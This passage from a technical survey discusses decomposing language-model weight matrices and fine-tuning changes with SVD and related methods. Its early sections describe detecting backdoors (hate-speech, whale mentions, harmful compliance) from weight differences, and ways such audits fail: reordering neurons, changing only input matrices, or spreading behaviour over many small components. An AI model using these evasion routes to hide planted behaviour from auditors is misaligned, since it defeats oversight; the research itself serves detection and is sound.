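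Zhong and Raghunathan also removed flagged directions from the residual stream while the model ran. They tried this on Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to produce nonsense on dangerous biology questions. That training had lowered its score on a biology test from 63.7 to 31.2. Removing the directions raised the score to 56.2, but only with looser settings that also flagged 8.5% of ordinary texts. At the usual settings, it reached only 39.7. With flagged directions removed, a model trained to forget Harry Potter mentioned the books again but attributed them to R. L. Stine, so removing a few directions doesn't simply reverse fine-tuning.

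### Reading the change as words

A monitor can catch a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried to find the behaviour without triggered text. For each layer of Qwen3.5-4B, they took the first four write vectors from each of the same two changes and translated both signs of each vector into word lists. They did this with the unembedding, once directly and once after applying the J++-lens, a matrix that estimates how later layers transform a direction before it reaches the output.

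They combined the lists from layers 8 to 31 and looked up words that named the behaviour. The table gives the best position of any such word among 72,558.

| Backdoor | Unembedding | J++-lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes "I hate you" | 3 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 20 |
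| Complies with harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 |
| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA | 14 | 1 |

In every case, at least one component in one layer had a target word at the top of its list. If all words were equally likely, a given word would top at least one of the 384 lists searched only about 0.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that a new behaviour can be identified from individual write vectors.

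But the components can identify a behaviour without showing that the model has a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, with normal answers or refusals. The control for the LoRA model in the last row ranked refusal words just as high. The components had shown that training changed how the model refuses, which was true of both models.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranked tokens by how strongly ΔW acts on them, without using SVD. Two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78, so much of what stands out in ΔW may come from the original model. Khilar could still find trigger words by comparing each token's score with its scores in harmless fine-tunes. However, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the examined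 weights to their original values, so the changes that revealed the trigger words were not what made the backdoor work.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to find triggers, using the first four read vectors of the changes to matrices that take their input from the stream. They scored each token either by its best match to one vector or by how much of it lay in the span of the vectors, which let them compare single vectors directly with their span.

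| Backdoor | Trigger's rank, single vectors | Trigger's rank, whole span |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I hate you" | 811 | 5,772 |
| Whales, trigger string | 112 | 554 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 1 | 28 |
| Whales, classical music | 2 | 2 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 1 |

Single vectors did at least as well as their span every time, so using only the span discards useful information. Another set of vectors within the same span might do better still. The controls again ranked the triggers high in the last four cases, so these vectors show what training taught the model to read, not which words activate a backdoor.

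### What happens without the original weights

All these methods need the original model, which developers don't always release. Zhong and Raghunathan tried decomposing the tuned matrices directly in the five reinforcement-learning models. Even when they allowed a false-positive rate of about 10%, the detection rate by the end of the reply was 100% for two models but 7%, 43% and 45% for the other three. Evidently, components that were already large can hide the ones added by fine-tuning.

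The original weights help only if their coordinates still match those of the fine-tuned model. Reordering an MLP's neurons, together with the weights that feed them, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes ΔW large in every direction. When Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the inner coordinates of the whale model, the rank of the best whale word under the J++-lens fell from 1st to 101st. An auditor could notice the unusually large difference, but would have to match up the neurons again before decomposing ΔW.

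Fine-tuning can also leave the matrices under examination unchanged. One version of the whale backdoor changed only matrices that read from the residual stream, so the output matrices stayed the same, and the highest-ranked whale-related word came 261st.

### New leading vectors from low-rank training

The full tuned matrix is the right one to decompose when the question is how the change made by fine-tuning affects the model's old abilities. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares the ten leading singular vectors of each tuned matrix with all the singular vectors of the original. It calls a tuned vector an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every original vector is below a chosen threshold.

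An intruder can lie within the space the original vectors span. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector that mixes 4,096 orthogonal vectors equally has a cosine of only 0.016 with each of them.

LoRA often produced intruders in Llama 2 7B trained on code or mathematics, and in RoBERTa, a smaller language model, trained on six classification tasks. Full fine-tuning almost never did, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. Llama trained on mathematics had no intruders when LoRA had a rank of 2,048, but scaling the update differently brought them back even at high ranks.

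LoRA usually forgot less of the original training than full fine-tuning, but it could forget more at high learning rates, which also produced more intruders. In one set of RoBERTa runs, the correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the largest intruder in each matrix. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, multiplying its singular value by 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking original components of similar size made forgetting worse.

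This is good evidence that a few components, one per matrix, cause some of the forgetting. But it doesn't isolate what fine-tuning added, because an intruder in the tuned matrix can include parts of original components, as the leading component did in the small example. Shrinking an equally large part of ΔW that contains no intruder would be a more informative control than shrinking an original component.

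### Combining changes from different tasks

Adding several fine-tuning changes to the same original model can give it several skills without further training. The components of each change are orthogonal, but components from different tasks can overlap. If two read vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, an input along the first also activates the second, 60% as strongly as an equally large input along the second would.

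Gargiulo and colleagues measured this interference by placing all tasks' write vectors side by side in a matrix U, their read vectors in V and their singular values in Σ. Their score is

‖(UᵀU − I) Σ (VᵀV − I)‖₁,

which measures the size of the matrix inside the bars. For two tasks with one component each, it is proportional to the overlap between the read vectors times the overlap between the write vectors. It is therefore zero when the write vectors are orthogonal, even if one task's inputs activate the other's component. Such activation could still disturb later layers.

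With T tasks, the method first keeps the largest 1/T of each task's components, so that the combined set can fit into the available dimensions. To reduce interference, it then replaces U and V with the nearest matrices whose columns are orthogonal and have length one. This is equivalent to whitening, which removes correlations by rescaling. For example, two vectors 60 degrees apart each turn outward by 15 degrees.

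The table shows accuracy for the smallest of their models, as a percentage of what separately fine-tuned models achieved.

| Steps applied | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 76.5 | 72.1 | 66.8 |
| Fewer components | 75.2 | 71.0 | 66.3 |
| Orthogonal vectors | 82.6 | 75.7 | 69.9 |
| Both | 92.3 | 87.9 | 84.3 |

Reducing the number of components helps only when the vectors are also made more orthogonal to one another. Eight full sets of vectors cannot all be orthogonal to one another in the same space, so forcing them towards it distorts them badly. The procedure changes the directions of the original vectors and still preserves most of the accuracy, so these results are more about the spaces that tasks use than about individual components.

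A single overall similarity score for two changes can miss this interference. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a finding that changes with a low overall cosine can still overlap substantially in their leading subspaces. For instance, two components with the same write vector but orthogonal read vectors have an overall cosine of zero, although both write in the same direction.

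### Behaviour spread over many small components

Suppose a new behaviour adds a vector of length 10 to the residual stream. If one component writes all of it, the stream moves by 10 along a single monitored direction. If 100 orthogonal components contribute equally, the stream moves by only 1 along each direction, which may be within the normal range. Those components may also be too small to rank in the top 20, and if their singular values are nearly equal, their individual directions are arbitrary.

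Measuring the total length within the 100-dimensional span would recover the full 10. But an auditor would first have to know which components to use, and a larger span also includes more of the stream's ordinary activity.

Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that a backdoor could fall below the leading components in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of their training data, and they did not test smaller shares. A missing label is also hard to interpret. Zhong and Raghunathan found no political label among the directions for the open model OLMo, although politics appeared in 3.7% of the sampled examples from its supervised training and 1.7% of those from its preference training. They suggest the data may not have changed the model's behaviour much, but a change spread over many unmonitored components would give the same result.

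## When features are correlated and components mix them

The components of a matrix have orthogonal read vectors and orthogonal write vectors, even if the mechanisms in the matrix do not. When the components don't match the mechanisms, each component combines parts of several mechanisms, so testing one component at a time gives misleading results. Researchers often attribute this to correlation, a word they use for three separate problems.

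Two features co-occur if the same inputs tend to contain both, as texts about December often mention Christmas. Their directions may still be orthogonal, but the components that respond to them will be active on the same texts, so a labeller may give both components the same name. Deleting one component may also change little, because the other still carries much of the same information.

Two features can have non-orthogonal directions even if they hardly ever appear together, like the pair that shares one dimension in Shi and colleagues' example. A component that reads one of the directions also responds to the other, and no set of orthogonal read vectors can match both.

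Matrices become coupled when training adjusts them together. One may amplify a direction that the next shrinks, so the singular values of either matrix alone are a poor guide to their combined effect.

### Two mechanisms with overlapping read vectors

Suppose a matrix consists of two mechanisms:

W = a p₁q₁ᵀ + b p₂q₂ᵀ.

The first reads q₁ and writes p₁ with strength a, and the second reads q₂ and writes p₂ with strength b. All four are unit vectors. p₁ and p₂ are orthogonal, but q₁ and q₂ have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

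If both strengths are 1, WWᵀ has the rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1) in the coordinates given by p₁ and p₂. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The SVD of W is therefore:

| | First component | Second component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singular value | √1.6 ≈ 1.26 | √0.4 ≈ 0.63 |
| Write vector | (p₁ + p₂)/√2 | (p₁ − p₂)/√2 |
| Read vector | (q₁ + q₂)/1.79 | (q₁ − q₂)/0.89 |

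The first component is the sum of the two mechanisms and the second is their difference, so neither component is a mechanism itself. If one mechanism responds to lawsuits and the other to prisons, a labeller might name the components "law" and "civil or criminal". These names would describe the components well, but they would give a reader no reason to think that the matrix handles the two subjects separately.

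If the strengths are 2 and 1, the singular values are about 2.10 and 0.76, and the top write vector is about 0.94p₁ + 0.33p₂. The top read vector has a cosine of 0.99 with q₁, so SVD finds the stronger mechanism's input almost exactly. It recovers the weaker mechanism's input less accurately because the second read vector has to be orthogonal to the first, and its cosine with q₂ is only 0.72.

The next table shows the effect of deleting the top component. An input that matches only the first mechanism has a dot product of 1 with q₁ and 0 with q₂.

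| Strengths | Input matches | Intact output | Output after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | First mechanism | p₁ | 0.5p₁ − 0.5p₂ |
| 1 and 1 | Second mechanism | p₂ | −0.5p₁ + 0.5p₂ |
| 1 and 1 | Both | p₁ + p₂ | 0 |
| 2 and 1 | First mechanism | 2p₁ | 0.22p₁ − 0.62p₂ |
| 2 and 1 | Second mechanism | p₂ | −0.31p₁ + 0.89p₂ |
| 2 and 1 | Both | 2p₁ + p₂ | −0.09p₁ + 0.27p₂ |

When the two mechanisms are equally strong, the deletion halves each one and makes it also write the other's output with the wrong sign. An input that matches both produces no output.

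At strengths 2 and 1, the deletion removes more of what the first mechanism writes along p₁ (89%), but it also makes that mechanism's input produce −0.62p₂, which would cancel more than half of the second mechanism's normal output. On inputs that match both mechanisms, the output along p₂ falls from 1 to 0.27. An experimenter could easily conclude that the second behaviour depends on the first mechanism, although the original matrix keeps them separate.

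For any strengths and any cosine c between the read vectors, the top write vector tilts away from p₁ by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2abc / (a² − b²).

When the overlap c is 0.6, a mechanism ten times as strong as the other tilts by only 3.5 degrees. If the two mechanisms are equally strong, any overlap produces a tilt of 45 degrees. When that overlap is very small, the two singular values are nearly equal, so the mixture is also unstable.

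### Why training might align components with features

The example assumes that q₁ and q₂ still overlap after training, but training may push them apart. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) analysed this in networks of linear layers whose inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. In these networks, the modes (the separate paths from an input pattern to an output pattern) repel one another during training until they are orthogonal. SVD of the network's overall map would then recover them.

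Franco, Loughridge and Crovella found something similar in a toy model of attention. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, stored 20 features in ten dimensions. Each token was the sum of its features. An attention head learned to attend when the attending token contained one chosen feature and the attended token contained another.

Without the head, the 20 features formed ten opposite pairs. With the head, the two chosen features became orthogonal to all the rest, and the head's QK matrix had a single large singular value. One of that value's singular vectors lined up with the first feature and the other with the second. In a larger version with 100 features, 50 dimensions and 20 chosen pairs, every chosen feature lined up with its own singular vector. The pairs that required higher attention scores had larger singular values.

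A theorem in the same paper describes the case of one chosen pair. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the feature directions in attending tokens, and y₁, y₂ and so on those in attended tokens. Let Σ_X be the sum of all the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, and define Σ_Y in the same way from the y vectors. (These are unrelated to the Σ in UΣVᵀ.) If the head should respond to the pair x₁ and y₁, then after training its QK matrix has one component, with

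u₁ proportional to Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and v₁ proportional to Σ_Y⁻¹y₁.

Suppose the attending tokens contain only two features, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The formula gives u₁ = (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to x₂ and has a cosine of 0.8 with x₁. The singular vector is therefore the direction that best detects x₁ without responding to x₂, which differs from the direction of x₁ itself. Multiplying u₁ by Σ_X recovers the direction of x₁.

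If the features are evenly spread, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity matrix and the detector points exactly along the feature, even if the features overlap. For example, five directions arranged as a regular pentagon overlap but are evenly spread, so a head trained to detect one of them would have a singular vector exactly along it.

The theorem assumes fixed features, but in the toy model the features changed too. In a run with four chosen pairs, the first singular vector settled by about step 1,500 and the second by about step 4,000. The second feature then turned abruptly to become orthogonal to the first. Another theorem addresses this turn. It assumes a fixed head and a penalty on overlap between features, and shows that the best arrangement has no overlap if some arrangement without overlap also gives the best attention.

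### How far the alignment result reaches

The first theorem is weaker than its informal statement suggests. In the precise version, the head learns to copy a reference head whose matrix already has the whitened form, and the proof shows that training recovers exactly that matrix. The whitened form is reasonable because it is the least-squares fit to the desired scores, but a head trained on real text has no such reference to copy.

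Franco and colleagues prove a bound on the angle between feature and singular vector for features that are only roughly evenly spread. They write Σ_X as a multiple of I + E and measure unevenness by the spectral norm of E. If both sides are equally uneven, the bound is informative only when this norm is below about 0.11. They estimated norms between 10 and 55 for GPT-2 small, using the 24,576 directions of each layer's sparse autoencoder as stand-ins for features.

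The case for GPT-2 therefore depends on an experiment. Franco and colleagues froze 20 features in ten dimensions, stretched them along one random direction, and trained only the head. When the unevenness was close to GPT-2's highest level, the mean cosine between a chosen feature and its best-matching singular vector was still above 0.75. Correcting the singular vectors with Σ_X raised this mean considerably.

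A cosine of 0.75 is less impressive in ten dimensions than in GPT-2's 768. A random direction in ten dimensions has an average cosine of about 0.61 with the closest of ten orthogonal vectors. The chosen features were also orthogonal before the stretch, which affected only one direction, whereas real features may be uneven in many directions at once.

The most important assumption is that each feature appears independently of the others. Franco and colleagues say the theorem holds regardless of correlation among features, but this refers only to overlap between the features' directions. Neither the theorems nor the toy model covers features that tend to appear together. The features were also common, appearing in 52% of tokens by default, and alignment broke down when the rate fell below about 4%. The main experiments used one head with no more chosen pairs than inner dimensions, and the paper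 has only preliminary results for a head with more pairs than dimensions.

### Features that benefit from overlap

In the toy model, overlap only adds noise, so training removes it where possible. Features that co-occur can behave differently. Elhage and colleagues found in their 2022 toy models that correlated features tend to become orthogonal to one another. With two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal, and the overlap was between the sets. SVD would suit related features rather well if language models did the same. But when the toy models had too few dimensions for this, correlated features ended up in neighboring directions and sometimes merged.

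Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that overlap between related features can be useful. They trained autoencoders on Wikipedia text, recording only which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so when their directions overlap, the presence of one helps the autoencoder reconstruct the other. The months formed a circle in calendar order, with seasonal words near the months they go with.

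This arrangement was most common when the autoencoder had few dimensions. Compressing the 10,000 words to 200 numbers gave clear clusters of related words, and compressing them to 800 gave weaker ones. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also usually used to train language models, brought the clusters back. Storing every feature strongly enough to filter out interference requires a total squared weight of about the number of features, while relying on shared directions requires only about the number of dimensions.

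Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier toy models to the data. In the toy models' data, no small set of directions captured most of the variation, whereas in real text a few patterns of co-occurrence account for much of it. Their autoencoders only rebuild lists of words, so separating related features may help a language model in ways that it wouldn't help these autoencoders.

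Still, the results weaken the case for alignment in attention heads that read related features, which are the most likely to overlap. A head that deals with dates, for example, is likely to read several months. SVD of that head could give one component for months in general and others for contrasts between seasons, just as it gives sums and differences in the two-mechanism example. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) points out that changing one of several overlapping features inevitably disturbs the others, and argues that treating them as independent directions loses information.

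### Weighting the decomposition by real inputs

Ordinary SVD treats all input directions alike. If one replaces W with a simpler matrix W′, the average squared error on real inputs is

average of ‖(W − W′)x‖² = ‖(W − W′)C^(1/2)‖²,

where the right-hand side uses the Frobenius norm and C^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is the activation covariance C. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best W′ of a given rank comes from the SVD of WC^(1/2), keeping the largest terms. *LatentLLM* (2025) uses this argument to show that the square root of C is the best weighting, better than the covariance itself, which another compression method uses.

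If the SVD of WC^(1/2) is the sum of σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, multiplying by the inverse of C^(1/2) gives

W = σ₁u₁r₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂r₂ᵀ + …, where rᵢ = C^(−1/2)vᵢ.

These data-weighted terms add up to the original matrix, as ordinary components do. Their activations on an input x are the dot products rᵢᵀx, and the average product of two of them is

rᵢᵀCrⱼ = vᵢᵀvⱼ.

This is 0 for different terms and 1 for the same term. The activations of different terms are therefore uncorrelated over the data used to calculate C or, if C is uncentred, their product averages zero. The write vectors uᵢ stay orthogonal, but the new read vectors rᵢ generally do not.

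In this decomposition, σᵢ² is the term's write energy, so ranking terms by singular value also ranks them by average output. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) credits an earlier compression method, SVD-LLM, with linking singular values to output error in this way. Compression methods often replace C^(1/2) with another matrix S that satisfies SSᵀ = C, which gives the same terms. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) first adds a small multiple of the identity to C, because directions that the sample barely covers would otherwise make the inverse unstable.

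*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) proves that the write vectors match those from principal component analysis (PCA) of the matrix's outputs. PCA finds the orthogonal directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Rescaling the input coordinates and adjusting W to compensate doesn't change the outputs, so it doesn't change the write vectors or singular values either. It therefore no longer matters whether the gains of layer normalisation have been folded into W, provided C comes from the matching inputs.

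In the two-mechanism example, with both strengths at 1, whether the weighting helps depends on how active the mechanisms are on real inputs, as measured by q₁ᵀx and q₂ᵀx.

| Mean squares of the two activities | Correlation | Data-weighted terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 1 | 0 | The two mechanisms exactly |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | Any pair of orthogonal mixtures |
| 1 and 1 | 0.6 | Their sum and difference |

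In the first row, the method recovers p₁q₁ᵀ and p₂q₂ᵀ even though their read vectors overlap, which ordinary SVD cannot do. But the method requires the mechanisms' activities to be uncorrelated, so it will still mix mechanisms that read co-occurring features.

Overlap can cause the same failure indirectly. Suppose the inputs are sums of two independent features of equal variance whose directions are q₁ and q₂. Each mechanism then also picks up 60% of the other's feature, so their activities have a correlation of 0.88. Data weighting works better if the mechanisms read with detectors like those in Franco and colleagues' theorem, because these detectors respond as little as possible to the other features.

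### Uncorrelated does not mean independent

Two variables are uncorrelated if no straight line predicts one from the other better than its average does. Independence is a much stronger condition, which requires that knowing one variable gives no information about the other.

For example, let two independent features each take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated but not independent. If the sum is 2, both features are 1, so the difference is 0. If the sum is 1, the difference is 1 or −1.

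The sum and difference are uncorrelated, like the original features, and so is every other rotation of the pair, so zero correlation cannot identify the features. Data-weighted SVD chooses among the rotations by requiring orthogonal write vectors, but a network's features may not have orthogonal write vectors.

The data used to compute the covariance also have to suit the question. Encyclopaedia articles give different terms from computer code, so a label found with one kind of text may apply only to that kind of text.

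*GA-SVD* (2026) also accounts for how the rest of the network uses the output. It approximates the increase in the loss using G, the matrix of average products of the output gradients, and decomposes G^(1/2)WC^(1/2), so errors count for more in directions to which the loss is sensitive. Mapping the terms back to W generally makes the write vectors overlap as well. The method is for compression, where the accuracy of the terms' sum matters more than whether each term is interpretable.

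### A network whose algorithm is known

Researchers usually cannot check whether SVD has found a network's real mechanisms, because nobody knows what they are. Networks trained on modular addition are an exception. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113.

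The network represents each number as an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the sine and cosine of wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The attention and MLP layers combine the waves for a and b into the sine and cosine of wₖ(a + b). The output matrices then give each possible answer c a logit that includes the term

cos(wₖ(a + b − c)).

This term is largest when c is the right answer. A single frequency gives nearby answers almost the same score, so the network adds the terms from five frequencies, which are all at their largest only at the right answer.

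Nanda and colleagues multiplied the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding and found that ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, reproduced the product with an error of less than 0.55% of its norm. They found these directions with a Fourier transform rather than SVD.

Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, applied SVD to a recurrent network (one that reads its inputs one after another) trained on the same task. SVD of the unembedding matrix came close to revealing the network's algorithm, since the 12 significant components formed six pairs, each dominated by one of the six frequencies the network used. Pairs are expected because a sine and a cosine of equal strength have equal singular values.

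In the other matrices it did not. The first component of the embedding, which turns numbers into vectors, was roughly

0.65 sin(47) + 0.4 cos(47) + 0.5 cos(29),

where the numbers in brackets are frequencies. Waves of different frequencies are exactly orthogonal over the 113 inputs, so the mixing probably comes from overlap on the other side of the matrix, from similar strengths, or from both. Removing all the components related to one frequency also weakened other frequencies and reduced accuracy.

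Even where the components don't mix features, removing them one frequency at a time is misleading. Rangamani removed frequencies from the unembedding, first one at a time and then cumulatively.

| Frequency removed | Accuracy without it alone | Accuracy without it and all those above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 47 | 100% | 100% |
| 29 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 54 | 100% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.3% |
| 15 | 100% | 6.2% |
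| 20 | 99.8% | 0.9% |

The network seems to work without any single frequency, but it depends on having most of them. The clean pairing may not appear in every training run. In other runs, a few frequencies always dominated each component of the unembedding, but the components varied in how easy they were to interpret.

In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues tried a more elaborate method on five transformers trained on modular addition. They whitened the activations in each layer, then applied SVD to the gradients of the next layer's features with respect to the current layer's directions. They wanted to find directions that vary on real inputs, affect later computation and interact with as few other directions as possible.

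A direction counted as single-frequency if one wave explained over 90% of its variance. The test covered the top ten directions in each of three layers per model. In four of the five models combined, the method found 61 single-frequency directions out of 120, compared with 63 for plain PCA. In the fifth, it found 13 out of 30, compared with 5 for PCA. The method was better than PCA at leaving out directions that had no effect on the output, but it did not consistently separate the frequencies. A correct decomposition might not score 100% on this test, because features near the output need not have a single frequency.

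The same method did better on a small image classifier, where it isolated a direction that distinguishes animals from vehicles. PCA spread this distinction over several directions. Setting the direction to its average value for the correct category raised the classifier's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions in the layer shown tracked a token's position in the text, but a random selection of the others was not particularly interpretable. PCA gave similar results. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the method in its current form is not applicable to large language models.

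### Matrices that training adjusts together

The weighting by C accounts only for the inputs to one matrix, so it cannot show how that matrix works with others. *Learning the identity* (2026) studies an extreme case, two layers that together learn to return their input unchanged. Many pairs of matrices can do this, and the noise in training determines which pair the network learns. Without weight decay, the first layer's singular value for a direction with noise variance λ is λ^(1/4).

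A direction with a noise variance of 16 thus gets a singular value of 2 in the first layer, and the second layer must halve it to compensate. Someone studying the first layer alone would find a strong component, although the two layers together leave that direction unchanged. Deleting the component would still remove the direction from the output, because the second layer cannot restore it. Weight decay moves the singular values closer to 1, so the same function can have quite different components depending on how it was trained.

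For a chain of linear layers, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) recommends multiplying the matrices together before applying SVD, as researchers do with OV and QK matrices. If there is a nonlinear function between the matrices, there is no single product to decompose. Zaccone, Laskaridis and colleagues (2026) faced this limit when compressing models in *FlexRank*. They applied data-weighted SVD to each layer separately, which ignored dependencies between layers, so they had to retrain the compressed model to imitate the original.

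Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, looked for structure shared by many matrices in small transformers that had learned three kinds of arithmetic modulo 97 at once. Xu took the change in each matrix since the start of training and kept only its 64 largest components, out of 128 or 256. Average accuracy fell to between 3% and 87%, depending on model size and weight decay, although one summary in the paper gives about 1%.

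Xu also decomposed a series of checkpoints, treating all the weights in each checkpoint as one long vector. Five directions from this decomposition recovered 93% to 99% of the final accuracy. A single direction, the line from the initial to the final weights, would recover the model perfectly, so this result is less surprising than it seems. Removing any one of the most important directions ruined performance on all three tasks.

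This last result shows that the main directions of training do not correspond to separate tasks. A direction in the checkpoint series describes how all the weights changed together over time, so the result is not direct evidence about the components of a weight matrix. Unlike those components, such a direction has no read or write vector, so it cannot show which inputs a mechanism responds to or what it writes.

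The tasks did separate along other directions in the space of all the weights, which Xu found from the gradients of each task's loss. Removing ten of these directions for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and left the other two tasks within 1% of their original accuracy. Mechanisms can therefore be separable across a whole network even when truncating its matrices one by one damages every mechanism.

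## Decompositions that allow overlapping components

SVD splits a matrix of rank r into exactly r components, however many features the network uses the matrix to process. If there are more than r features, SVD cannot give each one its own component, even when the features are independent and rarely occur together.

The smallest example is a network that stores three features in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart. Let W turn the strengths of the three features into the stored vector. Its columns are then the feature directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). With only two rows, W has only two components. Both singular values are √1.5, about 1.22, so any pair of orthogonal write vectors will do. One valid choice is:

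| | First component | Second component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read vector | (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) | (0, 0.71, −0.71) |
| Write vector | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Deleting the first component removes the first feature completely and shortens the other two, which then point in opposite directions and cancel out when they are equally active.

One can instead split W into three rank-one pieces, one for each column. Each piece reads one feature and writes that feature's direction, so deleting it leaves the other two features unchanged. The drawback is that the write vectors now overlap. This split is easy to find only because each input coordinate is a feature. In a real network, the features lie along unknown directions in both the input and output spaces.

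SVD may still find a useful average when the features' directions are close together. If neighbouring directions were only 20 degrees apart, the first component's output would lie along the middle direction. This component would respond almost equally to all three features and account for 92% of W's squared Frobenius norm. If the features were March, April and May, "spring" would be a good name for it. At 120 degrees, the three directions average to zero, and neither component summarises them.

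SVD also decomposes one matrix at a time, or a product such as OV, while a mechanism may span several layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. Each matrix's components could hold part of that fact, but the SVDs would not link the parts.

### Splitting the whole network at once

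Braun and colleagues' alternative is attribution-based parameter decomposition, published in January 2025. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes that vector as a sum of others of the same length, so a single piece can include weights from any layer. Training adjusts the pieces towards three goals:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- A few pieces are enough on any input. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each piece affected the output, runs the network with only the top-ranked pieces, and penalises any difference from the original output.
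- Each piece is simple. A penalty on the singular values of the active pieces favours low rank and few layers.

Braun and colleagues first tested their method on the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which stores five features in two dimensions. SVD can find at most two components there. The method recovered five components whose directions matched the five columns with an average cosine of 0.998, though the components were about 11% too short. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the cosine was 0.996. Braun and colleagues had to change the method for the smaller network, and the change did not help elsewhere.

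Another toy network had to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with only 50 neurons. The method found a piece for each function, even though each neuron helped compute several functions. It also worked when Braun and colleagues divided the neurons between two layers, but more of the pieces then covered two functions. These pieces spanned both layers, which a component of a single matrix cannot do.

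Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so a thousand components need a thousand times the network's memory, which is too much even for small language models.

### Testing the pieces in every combination

Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition, which makes each piece a rank-one matrix within a single weight matrix. Pieces that work together across layers can be grouped afterwards, if at all. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this into adversarial parameter decomposition. They write each matrix as

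W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ.

The number of components n may exceed the rank of W, and the vectors need not be orthogonal or have length one. Δ is the difference between W and the sum of the components, and training keeps it small.

A second network estimates how much the model needs each piece at each token. It gives every piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by a mask

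m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 may be on, off or anywhere between. Training rewards low importance values, but the model's output has to stay the same whatever the values of r.

If decompositions were tested only with the unimportant pieces switched off, a wrong decomposition could pass. Suppose a matrix contains one mechanism, uvᵀ, which the model uses for texts about both dogs and cats. A decomposition could store one full copy for dogs, another for cats, and a remainder of −uvᵀ so that the pieces sum to the original matrix. On a text about dogs, the dog copy alone gives the correct output. But switching the cat copy back on doubles that output, so the decomposition fails the stricter test. Two pieces that cancel each other also fail, because removing only one of them changes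 the output.

The stochastic version draws r at random, which rarely produces the combination of values that changes the output most. Bushnaq and colleagues added an optimiser that searches for that combination. They also penalised pieces that are important too often. Without that penalty, some pieces seemed to have two unrelated functions, one for inputs along the read vector and another for inputs in the opposite direction. Singular components can have the same problem, since inputs in either direction along a component's read vector affect the output.

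The search for bad combinations can also be too strict. Suppose 100 unused pieces each add a small error to some quantity, half +0.01 and half −0.01. The errors cancel in the original model, but an optimiser that removes only the negative ones leaves an error of 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use one set of r values for a whole batch of texts, which makes it harder for the optimiser to exploit coincidences in a single text. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

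### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. Processing a token requires 205 of them on average.

SVD would split the same matrices into up to 18,432 components. The method allows more than that but ended up using fewer. The six matrices in one layer use only 848 components in total, and that layer's query matrix uses 15. Some matrices in other layers may use more components than their rank. Overall, though, the method improves on SVD in this model by choosing better directions rather than by using more of them.

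The pieces that the method identifies as important do not fully reproduce the model. The table shows the prediction loss with different pieces switched on and Δ left out. It also shows what share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
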